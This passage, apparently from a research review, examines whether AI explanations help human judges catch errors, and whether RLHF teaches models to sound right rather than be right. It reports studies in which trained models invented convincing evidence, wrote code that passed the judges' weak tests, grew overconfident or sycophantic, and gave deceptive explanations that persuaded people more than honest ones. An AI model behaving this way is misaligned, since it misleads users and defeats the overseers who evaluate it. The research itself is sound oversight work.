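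Experimenters can test whether an explanation helps judges or only persuades them by replacing a good justification with a bad one. Judges who check the reasons should then accept the recommendation less often, while judges who treat them as a cue should accept it about as often as before.

### Empty reasons

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tried an extreme version of this test, a reason with no content. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard "because I'm in a rush", and the rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.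 The table gives the share who agreed:

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for big ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond automatically to the form of a request unless agreeing takes some effort.

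Popular accounts often leave out the big favours and conclude that any reason will do. The groups asked for small favours were also tiny. Gelman points out in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that each had only 15 or 16 people, so the rise from 60 to 93 percent is the difference between 9 people and 14. When small and big favours are combined, 37.5 percent agreed without a reason and 50 percent with an empty one, a gap of 12.5 points with a standard error of about 11. Gelman considers the data too noisy to show either that empty reasons work or that they work only for small favours.

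A partial replication contradicted the original study. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) reported three studies at copying machines and a fourth with undergraduates. In the first, people were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. The next two studies did not reproduce the 1978 result. According to Gelman, Langer and her co-authors replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the popular one. Folkes also changed the wording and conditions, so these studies did not repeat the original experiment exactly.

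All these experiments measured whether people granted a favour, and someone can let a stranger go first without believing anything in particular. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues cite a study closer to AI advice. In it, Eiband and others (2019) found that empty explanations could increase trust in an intelligent system. If the pattern at the copying machine is real, it suggests that people pay attention to the content of a reason when they have something to lose.

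### Explanations for right and wrong advice

When an AI is more accurate than the people it helps, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will improve their accuracy, whether or not they understand its reasons. Many researchers hoped that explanations would do more than this and help people catch an AI's mistakes, because the reasons for a wrong answer should look wrong. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all the experiments that seemed to support this hope, the AI was more accurate than people working alone or with its help. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time.

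Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. Participants decided whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the test questions. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short written argument for an answer. Each group had about 100 people, who earned money for every correct decision and learned the right answer each time.

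This study measured the accuracy of people's final decisions. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the recommendation and confidence score were right 89 percent of the time, more often than either the AI or people working alone. Accuracy was 88 percent with highlighting for the recommended answer. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score on any of the three tasks.

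This average combined two opposite effects. Explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which tended to make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, highlighting the reasons for the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

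A more recent experiment found much the same with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, technical details and the AI's verdict. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants also read an explanation, some saw two further verdicts from the same model, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical details, and some got both.

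People who got both additions accepted 77 percent of the right verdicts, compared with 68 percent for people who saw only the main verdict. They also accepted more of the wrong ones, 65 percent compared with 56. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = share of verdicts that are right × rise in acceptance of right verdicts − share that are wrong × rise in acceptance of wrong verdicts

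Using the unrounded figures, this gives 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4, or 5.1 percentage points, which matches the observed rise from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right only 40 percent of the time, their accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. Every group in this experiment would have been more accurate if it had accepted all the verdicts, because 75 percent of them were right.

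Explanations had a smaller effect than the full set of additions. They raised acceptance of right verdicts from 70 to 75 percent and of wrong ones from 60 to 62 percent. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, so the results don't show that people were using the reasons to catch errors.

The extra verdicts show how a justification can persuade people without helping them judge the advice. When the photographs and the technical details led to the same verdict, showing participants this agreement raised their acceptance of wrong advice from 62.5 to 75 percent. Yet the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether the two verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no sign that the advice was right. Participants may have treated one model's answers as if they came from two independent sources. Showing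 them a conflict between the verdicts made almost no difference.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Fact-checking has clearer answers than used-car pricing, which is partly a matter of opinion even for the three experts who supplied the correct answers. A wrong explanation can leave people who are checking facts worse off than having no help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons." The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote the explanations and reached the right verdict on 78 percent of the claims.

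There were five groups of 16 people, and each saw something different alongside the claims. The table gives their accuracy on the claims that the AI explained correctly and on those it got wrong, including for the groups that never saw its explanation:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
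| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |

Overall, explanations helped people about as much as passages did (74 percent accuracy compared with 73) and took them less time, 1 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the AI was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation were right only 35 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Many commented that the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages, even though the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. People also spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they probably didn't examine the wrong ones more closely.

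People given both the passages and the explanation took as long as people given only the passages, but when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 43 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the passages-only group. That difference is uncertain because each group was small. Showing people arguments for both answers, as in a short debate, reduced overreliance but also made them less accurate when the AI's single explanation would have been right.

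Some people did catch the AI's mistakes from the explanation alone, most often by noticing that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim about where a man had died and been buried, then gave facts that confirmed it. Readers can notice this without knowing the subject. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites related evidence that people are sensitive to whether a model's answers are consistent, but less so to whether they are correct. If a model made a mistake without contradicting itself, readers who rely on consistency would have little to help them catch it.

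In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry and colleagues tested explanations that an AI had generated to mislead. They measured belief, using 23,840 observations from 1,192 people. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than both honest explanations and false verdicts without an explanation. One possible reason is that a deceptive explanation isn't limited to the facts, so it can use whichever reasons sound best.

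### When checking is cheaper than solving

People may accept bad explanations because checking them is too much work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and that explanations in many earlier experiments had not made checking much easier. They had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI and measured how often they accepted its wrong answers. Explanations reduced this overreliance when they made checking an answer easier than solving the maze.

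A simple formula shows how such a judge might decide:

value of checking = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check exposes the error × cost of accepting a wrong answer

Suppose an AI tells a judge which of four exits a large maze leads to. The AI is wrong one time in five, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad for the judge as losing ten minutes of work. A check that catches every error is then worth up to two minutes of the judge's time. Solving the maze would take five minutes, so the judge does better to accept the answer without checking. But if the AI draws the route, the judge can follow it in 15 seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking is now worthwhile, and a judge who does it will notice every false route.

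Now suppose an AI tells a patient that lupus is causing her joint pain, rash and tiredness, and adds a fluent paragraph on how well the symptoms fit. She can read this in 15 seconds too, and confirm that she has all three symptoms, but she can't tell whether they fit some other illness equally well. If reading the paragraph exposes only one error in twenty, then at the same stakes reading it is worth 0.2 × 0.05 × 10 minutes, or six seconds. A thorough check might take hours of reading or a visit to a specialist, and the paragraph doesn't reduce that effort.

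A real patient has much more at stake than ten minutes, and may well see the specialist. Someone who rates a hundred such answers in a day for a fixed fee probably won't look anything up. How long checking takes also depends on who does it, since a rheumatologist might notice in seconds that the paragraph leaves out a more likely diagnosis.

Fok and Weld (2024) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make better decisions when it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that few explanations do. This would account for much of the evidence against explanations. People needed only about 17 seconds to judge one of Bansal and colleagues' reviews, so highlighting could save them little effort. It could also tempt them to stop reading too soon. One book review opened positively but ended negatively, and a reader could easily miss the ending if only the opening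 was highlighted. The explanations in the used-car experiment described how the AI had reached its verdict but, as Mishra and colleagues point out, gave people no further evidence about the car.

Being able to check an answer is different from knowing how the AI arrived at it. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes explanations that people find coherent from "faithful" ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful, but a judge who wants to know whether one answer is right may not need a faithful explanation. If a route through a maze is open, it doesn't matter whether the AI found it by a different method from the one it described. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict how the AI will behave in other cases.

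Explanations might also make checking easier by showing people where to look. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) cites work by von Zahn and others (2025) in which explanations helped people judge when to delegate a decision to the AI, as long as the explanations showed how the AI's reasoning differed from the person's own.

### Evidence one click away

If people skip checking because it takes too much time and effort, they should check more when the evidence is close at hand. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with a verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open with a click. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more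 or less certain, and a third got no explanation.

The main outcome was acceptance of the AI's verdict:

| Explanation | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on acceptance, participants' confidence in their decisions, or their trust in the AI. In every group, people accepted right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones.

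These results are evidence against a strong persuasive effect, but they don't rule out a weak one. Acceptance was 3 points higher for right verdicts and 4 points higher for wrong ones when the verdict was explained, which is similar in size to the 5 and 2 points in the used-car experiment. Warren and colleagues recruited only enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed one this small.

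Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three participants never opened any. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked. But explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. In the group without explanations, 83 percent of people opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two groups. People who trusted the AI more tended to report using its explanations more and the evidence less.

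The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. In one condition of Si and colleagues' experiment, people also had evidence, yet wrong explanations still misled more than half of them. But they had ten passages to read for each claim, averaging 188 words each, while Warren and colleagues' participants had two documents. Participants could also choose to "do more research" without having to do it, whereas someone at work would have to follow through.

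People who have the evidence may still not check it properly. Warren and colleagues had removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics in the documents as a sign that the source was respectable.

### Convincing people without changing what they do

The studies so far measured trust, belief, acceptance or accuracy. But people can find an advisor convincing and still do what they would have done anyway. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told people that they had entered a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone.

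The AI advisors wrote about eight times as much as the human ones and gave reasons for their recommendations far more often. People rated the AI advisors as more convincing and more trustworthy, both by about 0.9 standard deviations. But the average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant.

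This experiment is only a limited test of whether justifications persuade people. When advisors suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisors' £35.90, so both groups got similar advice. The AI also affirmed people's plans in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors, and people have little reason to change a plan that their advisor supports. The AI and human advisors differed in many ways besides the reasons they gave, and there was no correct amount to donate.

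An AI that argues for false claims can also change people's beliefs with little effect on their behaviour. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI could substantially change average belief in either direction, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. But the AI's arguments against the theory had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while its arguments for the theory had little effect.

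However, participants who had heard the AI argue for the conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI, than those who had heard it argue against the theory. Taken alone, these ratings would suggest that people preferred the misleading AI, even though the posts alone would be fairly reassuring. The ratings matter more for a developer who trains models on human approval.

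If the effort of checking explains these results, justifications should improve human oversight of AI only where judges can check the steps with as much effort as they are willing to make. Tests they can run on a program, or a link from a quotation to the right page, should help them reject wrong answers. A fluent rationale they can't test should make them approve more answers, both right and wrong. This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied the effort of checking while people rated AI answers for training.

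## Whether training on human approval rewards style over truth

If human judges approve confident, fluent answers that they cannot check, a model trained on their approval may learn to sound right instead of learning to be right. The argument has four premises:

1. Raters, the people whose judgments train the model, cannot fully check its answers.
2. Their ratings respond partly to style.
3. The reward model learns to score style.
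4. Optimising a chatbot against that reward model makes its style more persuasive without making its answers truer.

The conclusion needs all four, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### How much raters can check

Wen and colleagues' judges made many mistakes even before reinforcement learning, when the model had only learned to imitate answers and arguments written by people. On the reading task, they were wrong 41 to 43 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two possible answers. They used all their allotted time, but it was only about a fifth of what most people would need to read the passage.

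A second group of judges, ten computer science or electronic engineering students, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Although they could run it on their own test cases, they misjudged 31 percent of programs. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark that supplied the problems uses about 34. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49).

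Raters also give little weight to errors that take work to find. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, for ten kinds of error, while another group rated the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 compared with 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), presumably because refusals are obvious but factual errors take research to find.

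The first premise applies only where better checks are impossible or too expensive. Even there, it requires only that raters miss a fair number of errors and that style affects which ones they miss.

### Whether ratings respond to style

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions. They told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in one version, to be cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic, in another, and to use simple or complex language in two more. The models wrote 1,500 product descriptions, news summaries and answers to how-to questions. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the texts' quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers then carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate the true number of errors.

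The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about style, while the careful annotation found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowd's estimate of factual errors hardly changed with the complexity of the language. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing.

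Assertiveness also correlated strongly with rated quality (0.68), but this does not show that the assertive tone caused the high ratings. As Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, raters may describe a text as assertive because they already think it is good. A more capable model might also write texts that are both better and more assertive.

The hidden instructions provide better evidence of cause, because the researchers chose them. Assertive texts got slightly higher quality ratings than uninstructed ones, and cautious texts got the lowest. But the instructions changed more than tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model with this instruction said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead, an answer that would deserve a lower rating in any tone.

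Data that developers have used to train reward models show a smaller effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined four collections of answer pairs in which raters had preferred one answer to the other. Hedges appeared in 5.0 percent of the rejected answers and 4.5 percent of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers about 9 percent less often than plain ones. Emphatic answers, with phrases such as "I'm certain", also did slightly worse than plain ones. This mild preference for plain answers fits Teigen and Juanchich's results on plain statements. Some of the hedged answers may have been rejected because they were worse, since writers tend to hedge when they know less.

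Raters may also favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of preference data in which responses that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred.

But not every style sways people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, changing as little else as possible. In the jargon version, a plain remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and on average they slightly preferred the answers with less of the exaggerated feature (a correlation of −0.12). This is good evidence that raters can resist a style when it is exaggerated and they can see the same answer without it, which raters comparing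 two different answers cannot do.

### What reward models learn

A reward model learns whatever features help it predict the raters' choices, which can include features the raters did not care about. Bharadwaj and colleagues found signs of this in four reward models trained on the same large collection of preferences. In a sample of that collection, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. Those answers may often have been better for other reasons, such as precision, but the reward models also favoured jargon when it was almost the only difference between two answers. On the pairs testing jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time.

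Across the five features, the exaggerated style had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model, compared with −0.12 for people. The third premise therefore holds in a stronger form than the argument needs, since a reward model can reward a style that raters themselves dislike. This also means that improving the raters would not entirely solve the problem. (Some developers use language models as raters, and the ones tested here liked flattery much more than people did, but what persuades a model judge is a separate question.)

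For expressions of confidence, *Relying on the Unreliable* tested one openly available reward model on questions about capital cities. It scored only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", without the answer itself:

| Opening of the reply | Average reward score |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Emphatic, such as "I'm certain" | 0.82 |
| Hedged, such as "I think" | −1.86 |

The reward model's scores follow an order similar to that of the human preferences, but the gaps look far larger. If the scores work as the standard formula assumes, a lead of 5.9 points means people would prefer the plain opening to the hedged one 99.7 percent of the time. In the human data, plain answers had only a modest advantage. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because the raters saw whole answers that differed in many ways, while the reward model scored only the wording.

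In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better, and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. When reward models compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in this score, they consistently preferred the copy with a score of 7 to 10 over the one with 0 to 3. They did so for both the better and the worse answers. The reward models also picked the worse answer in a pair much more often when it had a high score and the better answer had a low one.

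Leng and colleagues point out that reward models are rarely trained on answers that end with a numerical confidence score. A reward model might treat "9" as a mark out of ten for the answer, though the researchers tried to prevent this by explaining the scale in the prompt. Together, this experiment and the results for ordinary hedges make it likely that many reward models of this period favoured confidence itself. Developers can instead train reward models to penalise false confidence.

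### Why a small reward for style is enough

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point if an answer is correct and 1.5 points if it is assertive. A wrong, assertive answer scores 1.5 and a right, hedged answer scores 1. By the formula that reward models use, known as the Bradley–Terry model,

probability that the wrong answer wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.5 − 1)) = 0.62

The wrong answer wins 62 percent of the time because tone is assumed to count for more than truth. That assumption may seem extreme, but making correctness count for more wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose correctness adds 3 points and assertiveness only 0.5. The right, hedged answer then beats the wrong, assertive one 92 percent of the time, but a model can still raise its score by making every answer more assertive.

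Consider a model that answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and, unusually, can tell which of its answers are wrong. Its average score depends on when it hedges:

| When the model hedges | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always | 1.8 |
| Only when it is wrong | 2.1 |
| Never | 2.3 |

Hedging only the wrong answers would help readers most, but the model would score 0.2 points lower than if it never hedged. Switching from always hedging to never hedging raises the score by 0.5 points. To gain as much by knowing more, the model would have to answer about 17 more questions correctly out of every 100. Changing the tone is much easier, and on questions the model cannot answer, it may be the only way to raise the score.

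This calculation assumes that assertiveness earns the same bonus for right and wrong answers. Tenney and colleagues' witness experiments suggest that people punish a confident mistake more heavily if they notice it. Suppose that a rater who catches a confident mistake scores it 2 points lower than the same mistake with a hedge, and that assertiveness otherwise still adds 0.5. If an answer has a 40 percent chance of being right, and raters catch a share q of mistakes, then

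average gain from dropping the hedge = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6q) − 2 × 0.6q = 0.5 − 1.5q

Bluffing benefits a model only if raters catch less than a third of its mistakes. Before reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues' judges caught more than half of the wrong answers on the reading task. Raters like them could therefore teach a model to hedge when it should, if they penalized confident errors this heavily and the reward model learned to do the same. This argument depends heavily on the size of the penalty, which is assumed here to be 2 points. The preference data described above do not show how large the real penalty is.

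### How optimisation magnifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed mathematically what happens when a developer optimises a model for a biased reward. They focused on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their results apply to any feature of an answer. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. β measures how hard the developer optimises, and it grows as the developer weakens the penalty for drifting from the original model.

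If a feature always adds the same amount to the reward, which is a simplification, this gives

new share = old share × e^(β × bonus) / (old share × e^(β × bonus) + 1 − old share)

Suppose that half of the original model's answers are assertive and that assertiveness adds 0.5 points. The share of assertive answers rises to 62 percent when β is 1, 88 percent when β is 4, and 99 percent when β is 10. With this 0.5-point bonus, raters prefer the assertive version of an answer only 62 percent of the time, but a model optimised hard enough will nearly always be assertive.

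The same process magnifies the reward for truth. If correctness adds 3 points to the reward and the original model answers a question correctly half of the time, then even with β equal to 1 it will answer correctly 95 percent of the time after training. But if the original model is right only 1 percent of the time, the same training raises this to just 17 percent, and if it is never right, training changes nothing. Correctness also earns no bonus if the reward model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Whether optimisation raises style "without raising truth" therefore depends on how often the original model answers correctly and how well the reward model recognises correct answers.

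In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, which changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tested. However, the theory describes an ideal that real training only approximates. They also show that the effect need not grow steadily with β, because a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can dominate.

### Whether models become more confident

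Several comparisons suggest that models express more confidence after training on human preferences, though most have some weakness. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared three versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When asked to express their certainty, the original version and the one trained to follow instructions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained with RLHF did the opposite. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than other models whose answers had the same rated quality. The researchers call this finding preliminary because the models came from different companies and differed in other ways.

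Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of models before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence was spread over much of the scale before training and concentrated near the top afterwards. This increase would be justified if the models had also become more accurate. In their main experiment, the researchers trained models and measured calibration error on six sets of questions. They say ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. When Llama 3 answered without writing out its reasoning, calibration error fell on four of the six sets. For Mistral, another small model, it rose on five, but by less than 0.02 each time. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that preference training makes models more confident than that it makes them more overconfident.

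### Persuasion without accuracy

Wen and colleagues tested the whole argument by having human judges evaluate a model before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the judges' own habits. Judges assessed answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written them.

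Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were correct:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
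| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so better answers cannot explain the rise in approval there. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than if they had guessed. In every setup, at least 71 percent of judges made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the increase either.

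Training changed the model's reasons and code as well as its presentation, so "style" is too narrow a word for what it learned. On the reading task, the trained model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and stopped contradicting itself, whereas contradictions had often revealed the untrained model's errors. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote. In one case, its program passed only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58 percent for the untrained model's program, yet only the trained model's program passed the judge's checks.

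The programming result also complicates the prediction that justifications help when judges can test them. These judges could test the programs, but they tended to write the same kind of easy tests that had determined the reward in training. Checking an answer protects a judge less if training has already selected for answers that pass that check.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for matching the true answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading answers.

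### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argue that the experiment made honesty almost impossible to learn. On the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but not check it. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. The critics had GPT-4o judge whether these openings contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 86 to 89 percent did not.

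When the critics repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time, regardless of the question, and then defend that answer. The missing text may also help explain the invented statistics about open-access journals, because a model that rarely sees the relevant part of a passage in training has little chance to learn to quote it accurately.

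Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three setups, reading with the general reward, but gave both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time, training on a learned reward made the model substantially more truthful. Its accuracy rose above 70 percent, compared with about 50 percent, the level of guessing, in the original experiment.

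The rerun changed several things at once, so the critics also tried the new model and instructions with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. But unlike in the original setup, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. Part of the original result seems to depend on the model or the instructions, and the critics did not separate their effects.

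In their reply, Wen and colleagues defend the flawed reward as part of the design. They argue that a rater in a hurry cannot check a long article, so a reward model without access to the article is a fair imitation of such a rater. They say that widely used training software often cuts texts short, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They also point out that they neither told the models to deceive people nor rewarded them for it, and that misleading human judges requires more than exploiting the gaps in a reward model.

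The defence is fairly convincing for the reward model, though it imagines a rater who knows less than the study's own judges, who had the passage and used it to catch some errors. It is weaker for the model in training, because someone who asks a chatbot about a document normally gives it the document, and even a developer with careless raters would want the model to be able to find the answer. The critics also object that the original paper did not mention the missing text.

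The critique does not settle the matter either. Chandna and colleagues showed that the trained model became more accurate, but they did not repeat the human study, so they could not show whether its remaining errors became more or less convincing. A model that is right 72 percent of the time could still defend its wrong answers persuasively. They also did not rerun the programming task, where the flaws were milder. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but question how strong that incentive is in ordinary training with paid raters.

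The original experiment is best read as an extreme case of what a model can learn when the reward model cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones and the model itself usually cannot find the correct answer. In the formula's terms, persuasiveness earned a bonus but correctness did not. The rerun shows that this changes when both models have the relevant information, at least on a reading task where the answer is in the text. Many of the questions for which developers most need human oversight fall between these cases, because the model may have the answer while the rater and the reward model cannot recognise it.

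### Signs in current systems

The clearest case from a deployed product involves a model's agreement with users rather than its confidence. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account by OpenAI that attributes a regression in the model's behaviour to overweighting short-term signals of users' preferences. Chandna and colleagues also accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to feedback from users rather than from hired raters. Users mostly judge whether an answer pleases them in the moment, whereas a company can give its raters instructions, time and references. Evidence about one source of feedback therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

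Commercial chatbots also show overconfidence, but its cause is hard to identify. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 percent of the time, hedged in only 7.5 percent of its responses and never declined to answer. In Ulmer and colleagues' own analysis of commercial models, stated confidence was off by as much as 44 percentage points. Neither study compared a model before and after RLHF, so the overconfidence could come from the pretraining text instead.

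*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a few components in small open models, mostly in the middle and later layers, inflated the models' stated confidence. Adjusting those components greatly improved calibration. But the study examined models that were already trained, so it does not show whether training on human approval caused the inflation.

The style that training rewards need not be confident. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that reward hacking makes models indifferent to truth, which leads to flattery, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Weasel words are the opposite of a firm claim, but they can also help an answer win approval, because a rater cannot easily mark a vague statement wrong. The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment favoured vagueness, so training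 with them would encourage weasel words too.

The evidence therefore supports the first and third premises well, the third perhaps more strongly than the argument needs. The second holds for hedging and for factual errors in assertive text, but raters' preferences are often modest, and people resist some of the styles that reward models favour. As for the fourth, there is good reason to expect optimisation to magnify whatever style the reward favours, but the claim that truth does not improve is much less secure. That claim held when the training had almost no access to the truth, but it failed in the one setup that researchers reran with access restored.

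## Human judges facing one AI advocate or two

A judge who cannot recognise a wrong answer might still reject it if a second AI system pointed out the error. Researchers test this by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side.

In the terms of the advice experiments, a consultant is a lone confident advisor that argues as firmly for a false answer as for a true one. If it defends the truth half of the time, then

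judge's accuracy = 50% + ½ × (share of true answers accepted − share of false answers accepted)

If consultants argue for the true answer half the time, a judge who believes all of them or none of them is right 50 percent of the time. A judge who accepts 90 percent of the true answers and 50 percent of the false ones is right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy depends only on the difference between the two acceptance rates, and a firm tone cannot create a difference if the consultant uses it for both true and false answers.

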